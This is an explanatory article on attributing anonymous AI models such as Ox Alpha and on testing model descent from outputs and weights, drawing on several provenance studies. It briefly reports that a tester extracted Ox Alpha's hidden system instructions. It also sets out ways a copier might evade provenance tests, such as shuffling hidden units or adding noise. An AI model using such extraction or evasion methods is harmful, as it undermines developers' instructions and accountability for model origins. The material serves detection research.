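The result that attracted the most attention came from Ben Davis, a developer who ran Ox Alpha on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Business Today reports a score of eight out of ten. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52% on the same tasks. One pass-or-fail attempt at each of ten tasks can't produce either percentage, so these figures must come from repeated attempts, partial credit or a different set of tasks.

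With only ten tasks, the uncertainty is large. Wilson's formula gives a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a small sample:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate of 0.8, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 49% to 94%. Both competitors' scores lie inside that range, so the test couldn't show that Ox Alpha was better than either. The formula also assumes that the ten tasks are a random sample of the benchmark, so if Davis chose easy ones, the true rate could be lower.

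Davis himself warned about the small sample, then ran the full benchmark, where Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting. 极客公园 reports a score of about 63% from a larger community retest and notes that this score wasn't audited either.

A model with a true success rate of 63% would still solve at least eight of ten tasks 22% of the time. If five people each ran ten randomly chosen tasks, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of them saw such a result, and people are most likely to share the most impressive result. Searching many missile programmes for a perfect start exaggerates reliability in the same way.

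The score is even weaker evidence of who made the model. GLM-5.3 scored 66.9% on a version of DeepSWE. If the published figures are comparable, eight successes in ten tasks are 3.6 times as probable for a model that performs like GLM-5.3 as for one that performs like GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 1.1 times as probable as for one that performs like Fable 5. A larger test would narrow the range but still not identify the maker, because models from several companies score close to 63%. A tester would need about 560 tasks for a margin of error of four points, and would still not know how much a new model's score should differ from that of its developer's last one. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored 46.2% on the same benchmark, more than 20 points below GLM-5.3.

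Other tests ranked Ox Alpha differently. On INDUCTION, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, it finished behind GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro and only slightly ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash. The tester, Serafim Batzoglou, had to send 551 requests to get 87 usable answers. He couldn't tell whether the model or its connection through OpenRouter caused the empty replies and errors.

### Technical traces of Ox Alpha

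Other developers looked for details unrelated to quality. One of them, known as unclecode, built a tool called modelprint that sends nine probes to an anonymous model and compares the responses with those of known models. By 23 August, Ox Alpha had matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine probes, including all four that measured token counts. No other company's best candidate matched on more than two of those four. The developer wrote that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity," because a company can run two different models on the same system.

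A larger comparison reportedly found that Ox Alpha's token counts matched GLM-5.3's on all 50 strings tested. Xiaomi's MiMo matched on 18, Gemini on 11, and DeepSeek and Kimi on nine each. These figures come from Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026), which summarizes an article that collected other people's measurements without redoing them. Tabbit could not recheck the original. The figures agree with modelprint's result but may partly repeat it, since unclecode was one of the article's sources.

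Error messages helped to show whether Ox Alpha came from Z.ai or from another company that had further trained a GLM model, because such a company would probably have used its own servers. Politis reports that a deliberately faulty request to Ox Alpha produced an error message with details of the internal system that pointed to Z.ai. According to Tabbit, the messages were identical to GLM-5.3's, including the numerical error codes. This made it much less likely that an unrelated company had built the model, although Z.ai could still have been hosting it for a customer.

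Ox Alpha accepted images and video, while the public GLM-5.3 accepted only text, which was an objection to the GLM theory. But Z.ai had another model that accepted images and video, GLM-5V-Turbo, and it and Ox Alpha reportedly turned four test clips into the same numbers of tokens (296, 296, 884 and 1,064). Four clips are a small sample, and another developer could have chosen the same settings for dividing up a video. Still, the match offered a possible explanation for how a GLM model might have gained the ability to process images and video.

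A report that Ox Alpha used OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer misled people about who made the model. According to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, the report undercut theories that the developer was Chinese and shifted suspicion to Microsoft's upcoming MAI 2. But the tokenizer was poor evidence against a Chinese developer, because at least one had already built on it. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) explains how the Chinese company 360 started with OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary and added common words and characters from Chinese and other languages, for a total of 158,000 entries. A tokenizer built this way could give the same token counts as OpenAI's on much English text and different ones on Chinese, so someone who tested mostly English could easily mistake it for the original.

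The model's internal design could also have been misleading. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, written after the release, describes a scaled-down GLM-5.2 structure combined with components in the style of Kimi and DeepSeek V4. Developers adopt each other's published designs, so an analyst who recognised only the borrowed components might have named Moonshot (Kimi's developer) or DeepSeek as the maker.

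### Similarity in writing

DEJAN compared Ox Alpha's writing with that of known models by using gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Compression saves space by replacing repeated passages with short references. If two texts share a lot of wording, compressing them together therefore takes less space than compressing them separately. The standard measure is:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

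C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of the two texts, and C(xy) is the compressed length of the two joined. Suppose two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 2,200 bytes, they share nothing that helps compression, and the distance is 1. If it compresses to 1,900 bytes, the distance is 0.75. DEJAN's method assigns an unknown text to the model whose known texts are nearest, which in this case was GLM.

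A more detailed style test measured 460 features, such as the frequency of common words and the use of punctuation. Tabbit's *12-Prompt Stylometry Fingerprint Study* (2026) reports that Ox Alpha was closer to GLM-5.3 than to any of six other models on all 11 prompts. However, the method was right only 72.7% of the time on models whose identity the tester already knew. Ox Alpha was also slightly closer to Gemini 3.7 Flash than to the older GLM-5, so similarity in style doesn't always match model family.

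The tester also drew 4,000 random resamples of the prompts, and GLM-5.3 won every time. These wins add little evidence, because GLM-5.3 was closest on every prompt and so had to win any resample of them. A formal test would need new prompts and several answers to each, because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next.

### What models answer about their own identity

When Reuters asked Hunter Alpha who had made it, the chatbot said it knew only its name, its size and the length of its context window. But it described itself as a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese. That description fit Xiaomi, but also DeepSeek and most of the other suspected makers.

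Ox Alpha's provider had given it hidden instructions to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. DEJAN got the model to reveal those instructions, and in a later exchange the model answered that it was GLM, made by Z.ai.

A model has no special access to the facts of its development, so the name it gives may come from its training or its instructions. A model trained on GLM's outputs could learn to call itself GLM even if another company had made it. The same answer would be very weak evidence if the provider had told the model to give it, but Ox Alpha's answer contradicted its instructions, so it was still better evidence than most.

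DEJAN presented the answer and the gzip result as independent confirmation of each other. They measure different things, but a rival's model trained on enough GLM text might pass both tests. The server errors were stronger evidence against that explanation, since copying GLM's writing wouldn't reproduce Z.ai's error codes.

### Limits of these cases

The leading guess was correct in two of three cases, which are too few to estimate how often such guesses are right. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 94%. The count also depends on when the leading guess is recorded. Z.ai was the most popular suspect for Ox Alpha early on, then the tokenizer report drew attention to Microsoft, and on 25 August, the day before the disclosure, Business Today still named both.

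People also didn't record their guesses in a form that allows fair scoring, because the published comments used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The Brier score, a common scoring method, squares the difference between a forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave DeepSeek a 60% chance of having made Hunter Alpha would score 0.36, while someone who gave it 95% would score 0.90. Correct guesses are probably also easier to find afterwards, because people have more reason to repeat them.

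People who guessed the right company often got the product wrong. Z.ai's Ox Alpha, for example, was a smaller, cheaper model, but many people had expected an upgraded GLM-5.3 with vision.

The developers in these cases also had little reason to hide their identities carefully. According to NDTV Profit, Z.ai used the anonymous release to collect feedback before a wider launch, so it needed to stay unnamed for only a few days. It instructed the model not to reveal its name but left recognisable token counts and error messages in place. A developer that wanted to remain hidden could use generic error messages and alter the token counts it reported. The table can't show how well outsiders would identify such a developer, because it includes only models whose makers came forward.

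## Testing a model's descent from its outputs

A developer can easily disguise the error messages and token counts that linked Ox Alpha to Z.ai, because they come from the service around the model. The model's answers are harder to disguise, since changing them can also make the model worse. Several research groups have therefore designed black-box tests that compare two models' answers and estimate whether one derives from the other. Such a test might show that a startup that claims to have trained its own model downloaded and fine-tuned someone else's.

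### Agreement on the next token

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's outputs close to those of its parent. Their test has five steps:

1. The tester collects a few thousand unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Sentences with an obvious next word are useless, because nearly every model would continue them in the same way.
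2. The tester gives each sentence to the suspected model, its suspected parent and several control models, which have no known connection with the suspected model. For each model, the tester records only the most probable next token.
3. The tester calculates how often the suspected model agrees with the suspected parent.
4. The tester does the same for each control, which shows how much agreement to expect by coincidence.
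5. The tester checks whether the suspected parent's agreement is significantly higher than that of every control.

For T prompts, the agreement between models f and g is:

μ = (1/T) × Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The bracket counts as 1 if both models give the same token for prompt xⱼ, and 0 otherwise. To compare μ with a control's agreement, μᵢ, the tester uses a z-test, which divides the difference by its standard error:

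z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Here p is the average of μ and μᵢ. Suppose the suspected model agrees with its suspected parent on 70% of prompts and with the closest control on 64%. With 1,000 prompts, z is 2.85. If the two true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would arise 0.2% of the time. This probability is called the p-value. With 100 prompts, z is 0.90 and the p-value is 18%, so the same six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

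An analyst who runs many tests will eventually get a low p-value by chance. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets stricter limits for smaller p-values. With ten controls, the smallest must be at most 0.5%, the next at most 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The correction is more cautious than necessary, because a false match already requires the suspected parent to beat every control.

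If the tester has no particular parent in mind, the procedure starts with a list of candidates. It finds the model that agrees most with the suspected descendant, and reports a match only if that model is a candidate and its agreement is significantly higher than every other model's. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this "winner-takes-all strategy" and proposes reporting a set of possible sources with a statistical guarantee.

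### How accurate the agreement test is

Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two benchmarks built from popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. The benchmarks cover more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. One consists of ten larger models and 100 fine-tuned versions of them. The other has 57 smaller original models, 383 derived models and 148 with no known parent.

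Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of real derivations that the test finds.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Nikolić and colleagues report precision of 90–95% and recall of 80–90% with 3,000 prompts. Precision falls as the tester uses more prompts. A small sample reveals only strong similarities, which usually come from descent, but a larger one also reveals weaker similarities, some of which have other causes, such as overlapping training data.

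More prompts can't raise recall indefinitely either. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in the first benchmark and 89% in the second, so a test that picks the most similar model can't have higher recall than that.

The choice of controls matters even more, much as the choice of comparison group did for missiles. Nikolić and colleagues normally used every original model in the benchmark as a control. When they used only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The second benchmark includes models specialised in areas such as medicine and programming. Two unrelated programming models may agree with each other far more often than either does with a general model, so a tester whose controls include no programming model can mistake a shared speciality for descent.

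*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this problem. It compares two Pythia models that the same developer trained separately on almost the same text. The two models agreed on 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned version on only 77%. The agreement test flagged the two separate models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts were passages from the Pythia training data, which may have increased the agreement. Still, the example shows that a tiny p-value can rule out chance without establishing descent. A control model trained on the same text would have revealed the mistake, but commercial developers rarely release one.

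### Stemma and shared wrong answers

The next token also depends on how the model receives the prompt. A chat service usually adds formatting and hidden instructions to the user's message, which can change the first word of the reply even if the substance stays the same.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, measured how much prompt format matters. They scored tests by AUC, the probability that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nikolić's agreement measure had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when each received prompts in its recommended format. Zhang and colleagues used the raw agreement rate without comparing it with the controls, so this isn't quite a fair trial of the full test.

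Their own method, Stemma, avoids much of the problem by asking multiple-choice questions. However a model words its reply, it picks one of four options or fails to give a usable answer. A decision region is the set of all questions for which a model picks a particular option:

R(d) = {questions q for which the model picks option d}

The regions divide up all the questions the model can answer. For questions near the boundary between two regions, the model is almost equally likely to give either region's answer. Fine-tuning shifts the boundaries, but the answer to a question well inside a region will probably stay the same.

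To build a fingerprint of the source model, a tester starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public test of knowledge in many academic subjects. The tester asks each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter. A question stays in the pool only if it meets three conditions:

- The source model picks the same wrong answer more than half the time.
- On average, it gives that answer at least as high a probability as any other option.
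- An unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, picks that answer less than half the time.

The tester then ranks the remaining questions, favouring those where the source model strongly prefers its wrong answer and the unrelated model rarely picks it. The top 40 form the fingerprint. The suspected model answers each of them in all four arrangements, and its score is:

score = answers that match the source model's / (40 × 4)

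Stemma uses wrong answers because good models share many correct ones even when they are unrelated. A teacher who suspects copying looks for shared mistakes for the same reason. Similarly, the Cyrillic markings on North Korea's Scuds were informative because they didn't help the missile fly. With 40 random questions, the official chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its parent on 32, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21. With 40 selected questions, the chat version matched on 39 and Qwen3-1.7B on 10, which is about what random guessing would give.

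Building the fingerprint requires the source model's numerical scores for every option, but testing the suspected model requires only its written replies. A developer can therefore use the method to check whether someone else's service runs its model, and anyone can use it to check for descent from a model with published weights. Outsiders usually can't build a fingerprint for a closed model such as Claude.

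Zhang and colleagues tested 56 published models in seven groups, each made up of an original model and its descendants. Three of the groups were Qwen models with similar designs and training but separate origins. Among 770 pairs, 98 related, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. With false alarms limited to at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of the related ones. With 40 random questions instead of selected ones, it detected only 14%.

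Stemma did even better when Zhang and colleagues varied how the service ran the model, with an AUC of 0.995 and a detection rate of 93.5%. They gave models role-playing instructions, asked them to reason step by step, added retrieved documents and changed the randomness of their answers. But these trials used only the official chat version of each model, so other developers had not trained the suspected models further.

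All of these results assume that nobody adapts the suspected model to evade the test. Stemma allows for a provider that knows the general method but not the 40 questions. Since the questions come from a public set, a provider could alter the model's answers to the whole set. Training on the correct answers would remove the shared mistakes and also raise the model's MMLU score, so a developer might weaken the fingerprint without trying to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing several sets of questions or writing private ones. Nikolić and colleagues also do not address deliberate evasion, although a provider could add noise to its model's outputs.

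In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) make small changes to each query and check whether each change affects both models' answers in similar ways, instead of comparing the answers themselves. On LeaFBench, a benchmark for such tests, they report better results than other black-box methods that need no training.

### How often a match is right

Even an accurate test can produce many false matches if few of the tested models are derived. Suppose a company checks 5,000 models for descent from its own, using a test that detects 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. If nearly all of the models are unrelated, the test will produce about 50 false matches, which could outnumber the true ones.

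| Share of models that are derived | Derived models flagged | Unrelated models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2,125 of 2,500 | 25 of 2,500 | 99% |
| One in fifty | 85 of 100 | 49 of 4,900 | 63% |

The likelihood ratio of a match is 85 in both rows. Only the prior odds differ, and they are lower for a model found by searching all of Hugging Face than for one already under suspicion.

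This also affects how to read the precision that Nikolić and colleagues report. Every model tested in their first benchmark had a parent among the candidates, so a false match could only mean naming the wrong parent. In the second benchmark, 383 of the 531 models (72%) were derived. With 2,000 prompts, the published precision and recall imply about 295 correct matches and 26 wrong ones. If half of the wrong matches involved the 148 models with no known parent, the test wrongly flagged about 9% of them. At that rate, its precision would be only about 15% in a population where one model in fifty is derived. The true precision could be higher, because some of the 148 may have unrecorded parents.

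Small benchmarks also can't measure a low false-alarm rate precisely. A 1% limit on Stemma's 672 unrelated pairs allows six false alarms, and Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.9% for the true rate. At 1.9%, the precision in the one-in-fifty example would fall from 63% to 48%. This interval is too narrow, because the same models appear in many pairs and Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using the pairs they were scoring.

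The problem is worse for *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), which tests for descent from Llama 3 8B on 13 derived models and 11 independent ones. A test that flagged none of those 11 could still wrongly flag as many as 24% of independent models in general, at 95% confidence.

Comparing one suspected model with many possible parents further raises the risk of a false match. With 50 unrelated candidates and a 1% false-match rate for each, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%, if the errors are independent. A second test adds little evidence if shared training data can produce false matches in both. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a Stemma score alone, and recommend considering it alongside documentation, licences and development records.

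### Tests based on training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to distinguish descent from shared training data. Developers usually shuffle their training texts, and a model memorizes texts from late in training slightly better than those from early on. If Bob fine-tunes Alice's model, his version should retain a faint trace of the order in which her model was trained on the texts. A model trained separately should not show that trace, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts.

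To run the test, Alice takes a sample of her training texts and measures how probable Bob's model finds each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so she subtracts the result for an unrelated reference model. She then calculates ρ, the rank correlation between these adjusted scores and the texts' positions in her training run. For n texts, she converts it into a test statistic:

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

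The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them detectable. If ρ is 0.01, then 10,000 texts give a t of 1 and a p-value of about 16%. With a million texts, t is 10 and the p-value is below 10⁻²².

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. The test detected descent in 35 of them (85%), with p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower. Separately trained Pythia models that had given misleading results on the agreement test showed no significant correlation with each other's training order.

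Such a low threshold largely removes the base-rate problem. If the false-alarm rate really is 10⁻⁸ and the test detects 85% of derived models, 99% of its matches would be correct even if only one model in a million were derived. The guarantee depends on Alice having shuffled her data properly, but it doesn't require suitable control models.

The test also exposed a documentation error. One widely used Pythia model is documented as trained on data with duplicates removed, but it showed no link to the order of that data. It matched the order of the version that still had duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

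Three of the models that mostly escaped detection had become much worse at predicting the original training text. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that in these cases Bob avoids detection but ends up with a considerably worse model. That model may still suit his purpose, though. One of the three is called fin-pythia, and a developer who wants a model only for finance may not care how well it predicts other text.

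The main obstacle is that usually only the developer has the training order. Companies may not want to reveal their data because of copyright claims or competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that companies disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders would also need proof that the order is genuine, because a dishonest accuser could examine the suspected model first and then invent an order that fits it.

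The number of queries is a smaller obstacle. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. If the service returns only text, Alice can estimate the probabilities from the model's replies. With one reply to each of three million prompts, the test of an OLMo model still gave a p-value of 0.00016.

Alice can also look for the trace in text that Bob publishes, without querying his model. One method counts short passages in his text that also occur in her training data, and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in the run. With about 1.3 million tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.025. Another method repeats the last part of Alice's training with the data in a new order, and checks whether Bob's text fits the original model better than the repeats. It worked on as few as 640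 tokens from an OLMo 2 model, with a median p-value of 0.0014, though results varied widely between samples. This method is expensive for a large training run, even if Alice repeats only 1% of it.

### Why distillation can look like descent

In a common form of distillation, training the student on the teacher's outputs reduces the average of:

−log P(student gives the teacher's token | preceding text)

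On average, this number is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. Training therefore directly increases the agreement that Nikolić's test measures, even though the student's weights may have started as random numbers.

Unrelated models in the second Nikolić benchmark agreed on about 33% of prompts on average. If distillation led a student to adopt its teacher's choice on a third of the remaining prompts, their agreement would rise to 55%. A tester could easily find that the student agrees with its teacher more than with any control model and wrongly conclude that the student is a fine-tuned copy.

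Shared mistakes don't rule out distillation either, because a student can learn its teacher's wrong answers too. Stemma's benchmark includes distilled models but doesn't measure this risk. Zhang and colleagues group each one with the model whose weights it started from, not with its teacher. For example, they count a Mistral model distilled from a DeepSeek model as a Mistral descendant, and the benchmark has no DeepSeek models to compare it with. The results therefore show that Stemma can often recognise a distilled model's ancestor, but not whether it would also mistake its teacher for one.

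The range of subjects in which two models share unusual mistakes might help show whether one is a fine-tuned copy of the other or a student trained on its answers. A fine-tuned copy could inherit mistakes in every subject, whereas a student that learned only programming from its teacher has less reason to share the teacher's mistakes about law or history. Shared mistakes across many subjects would be weaker evidence of copying if the developer had collected the teacher's answers on many subjects.

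The training-order test doesn't fully solve the problem, because it tests whether Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run, and a model that learned from her model's outputs is not. The experiments on published text show that those outputs carry a faint trace of her training order, so a model trained on them could in principle pick it up. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test distilled models.

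Under Cisco's rules, two models are related if one was formally distilled from the other, so matching a distilled model to its teacher would be correct. The same match would be a false alarm in a test for whether someone copied the weights in breach of a licence.

### Account records as evidence of distillation

A company that suspects distillation can also look at who has been using its model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

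| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

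Anthropic also relied on internet addresses and, in some cases, on reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. None of this evidence comes from comparing outputs, and the post doesn't report that a DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax model gives answers unusually similar to Claude's.

Account records can show who collected Claude's answers and roughly what they asked for, but not whether those answers were used to train a particular model. Similar outputs can suggest that a model learned from Claude, but they don't show how its developer got Claude's answers. The developer might have collected them itself, bought them, downloaded a public dataset or picked them up from web pages that other people wrote with Claude.

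The content of the requests narrows this gap. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade responses against set criteria, both of which are useful for training. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax was still collecting answers, though a company evaluating a competitor's new model might also switch quickly.

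Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic published a summary without the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with all three companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues in the same post that distillation explains a significant part of Chinese developers' rapid progress. None of the three companies had responded publicly to the accusations or to media requests for comment when TechInformed published its report.

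Indirect influence makes attribution harder still. Cursor's Composer 2 started from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic did not say which Kimi models, if any, had been trained on Claude's answers. If K2.5 was one of them, Composer 2 could resemble Claude even if Cursor never trained on Claude's answers itself.

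## Testing a model's descent from its weights

Output tests can wrongly suggest that one model descends from another when the two were only trained on the same text. A tester who has both models' weights can largely avoid this error, because trained weights keep traces of their random starting values, and developers who train models separately normally start from different values.

### Why separately trained models have unrelated weights

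Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers, which training then adjusts in small steps. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit combines the layer's inputs in its own way. At the start the units are interchangeable, because swapping two of them along with all their connections leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Which unit does which job after training therefore depends on the random starting numbers. A second model with different starting numbers may learn the same job, but probably in a unit at a different position.

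Testers often compare two lists of weights, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 random numbers centred on zero typically score within about 0.02 of zero.

Further training starts from the parent model's weights instead of new random ones, so unit 500 of a fine-tuned model usually has much the same function as unit 500 of its parent. A developer who wants to keep the parent's abilities also has a reason not to change the weights very much.

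Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, separated the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the data. He trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets, one of general web text and one of mathematics. Models with the same starting weights remained clearly linked even when trained on different text. Models trained on the same text from different starting weights developed some similar patterns in their attention layers, but their vocabulary weights showed no significant link.

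### A test with a known error rate

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. Models can meet this condition even if they learned from the same data, or if one learned from the other's outputs. The basic test has four steps:

1. The tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
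2. The tester shuffles the first model's hidden units at random, moving each unit's connections with it. The shuffled copy gives the same answers as the original.
3. The tester measures how similar the shuffled copy is to the second model.
4. The tester repeats steps 2 and 3, for example 99 times, and counts the copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is.

The p-value is then:

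p = (1 + copies at least as similar) / (1 + copies made)

If the models are independent, the original order of the units is just one more random order. It is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so a p-value of 0.01 occurs 1% of the time. If one model derives from the other, only the original order lines up with the second model.

The error rate is valid if neither the random choice of the first model's starting weights nor its training depended on the order of its units, which is true of standard methods. The test requires no assumptions about how the second model was made, so a developer can test a competitor's model without trusting the competitor's account of its origin.

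With 99 copies, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version that needs no copies. It pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then calculates how well the paired positions agree, using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and dᵢ is the difference in position between the two units in pair i. Suppose a layer has five units. The first three match units in the same positions, but the last two are swapped. The squared differences add up to 2, so r is 0.9 and the p-value is about 2%. Real layers have thousands of units, and the tester can combine the p-values from all the layers, so the evidence can become overwhelming.

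Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. In all 69 related pairs, the faster version gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One related model, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and then trained on 750 billion tokens. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed from it more in its next-token predictions than two independent models did.

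They also trained two models on the same dataset from different random starts and compared them at four stages of training. The 16 p-values from four tests ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what one would expect from unrelated models. A shared dataset had caused Nikolić's output test to give a wrong result on two Pythia models, but it didn't cause that error here. The comparison stopped at 18 billion tokens, however, and commercial developers train on far more.

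The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B. Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same design, gave a p-value of 0.57 against Llama 2.

Such small p-values also largely remove the base-rate problem in large searches, as they do for the training-order test. With a p-value threshold of one in ten billion, a search through thousands of unrelated models would almost certainly produce no false matches, and the test would still have detected every related pair in this experiment.

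A low p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. A tester needs release dates or development records to work that out.

### Hiding the link

Someone who copies a model can defeat the basic test by shuffling its hidden units, which takes almost no effort and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that works whatever order the units are in.

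The test uses the fact that layers in most current language models calculate two lists of hidden values and multiply them unit by unit. Anyone who shuffles one list must apparently shuffle the other the same way, or the model's answers will change. To compare two models, the tester matches their units twice, once for each list, and checks whether the matchings agree.

This test has no proven error rate, but its results for 141 independent pairs of models were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, while related pairs scored practically zero. It also worked when Zhu and colleagues tried to disguise a model's descent. They took Vicuna, which is derived from Llama 2, and replaced one of its hidden-unit blocks with a new one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. They did this separately for each of the model's 32 layers, and the test detected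 the link to Llama 2 every time.

The same method can show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's layers Meta had kept. The first layer has 14,336 hidden units in the larger model and 8,192 in the smaller one, and Meta seems to have picked those 8,192 from throughout the larger layer.

A copier could also replace the tokenizer. Zhang tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B by discarding its vocabulary weights, the numbers it stores for each token, and training new ones for a different tokenizer. His method looks for the reordering that best aligns two models' vocabulary weights. If c is the strength of the alignment and n is the number of values stored for each token, the p-value has the approximate limit:

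ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c²/2

The term n! accounts for the number of possible orderings. Here n is 896, so ln(n!) is about 5,199. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5 and c²/2 was 4,465, which is below 5,199 and so too small to show a link. After 12 billion tokens, c was 325.9 and c²/2 was about 53,100, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰. More training made the link clearer, presumably because the new vocabulary had to work with the old layers.

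Zhang's proof that such numbers are accurate probabilities assumes that one model's vocabulary weights are still random, which stops being true once training starts. The result is strong evidence of a link, but the exponent's accuracy depends on that assumption.

Adding random noise to the weights doesn't hide a model's descent well either. When Zhang added noise as large as the vocabulary weights to a small Qwen model, its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 50% to 27%, close to random guessing, but the alignment was still 99.8% of its maximum.

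### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that combines several simpler comparisons into one score between 0 and 1. It first compares the models' configuration files, which describe their size and design. If these don't settle the matter, it compares the weights in five ways:

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Token geometry | How the stored numbers for different tokens relate to one another |
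| Token magnitudes | How large those numbers are, which partly depends on how common each word is |
| Normalisation weights | Small sets of weights that rescale values as they pass through the model |
| Layer energy | How the overall size of the weights changes from the first layer to the last |
| Direct comparison | The cosine similarity of sampled weights in corresponding layers |

The score is a weighted average of these signals. If the kit can't calculate one of them, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the others. It also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because unrelated models often share one. StableLM and Pythia, for example, have the same tokenizer but no weights in common.

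Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit misclassified four of the 111 pairs, for an accuracy of 96%. The mistakes involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers or completely rebuilding a vocabulary, so all four seem to be related pairs that the kit missed.

A tool that makes no false matches in 56 unrelated pairs could still have a false-match rate as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about three in four matches would be wrong in a search where only one model in fifty was derived from the original. The score from Cisco's kit also isn't a probability. Cisco experimented to decide how much each signal should count, and if it did so on the same pairs it used to measure accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high.

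According to Cisco's announcement, the first stage can classify two models as related just because their designs are identical, but under Cisco's own rules, a shared design isn't evidence of descent. The kit doesn't always do this, since it correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, which have the same design.

### What counts as derivation

Cisco's definition of descent differs from the one behind Zhu's test in two cases:

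| Relationship between two models | Zhu and colleagues | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
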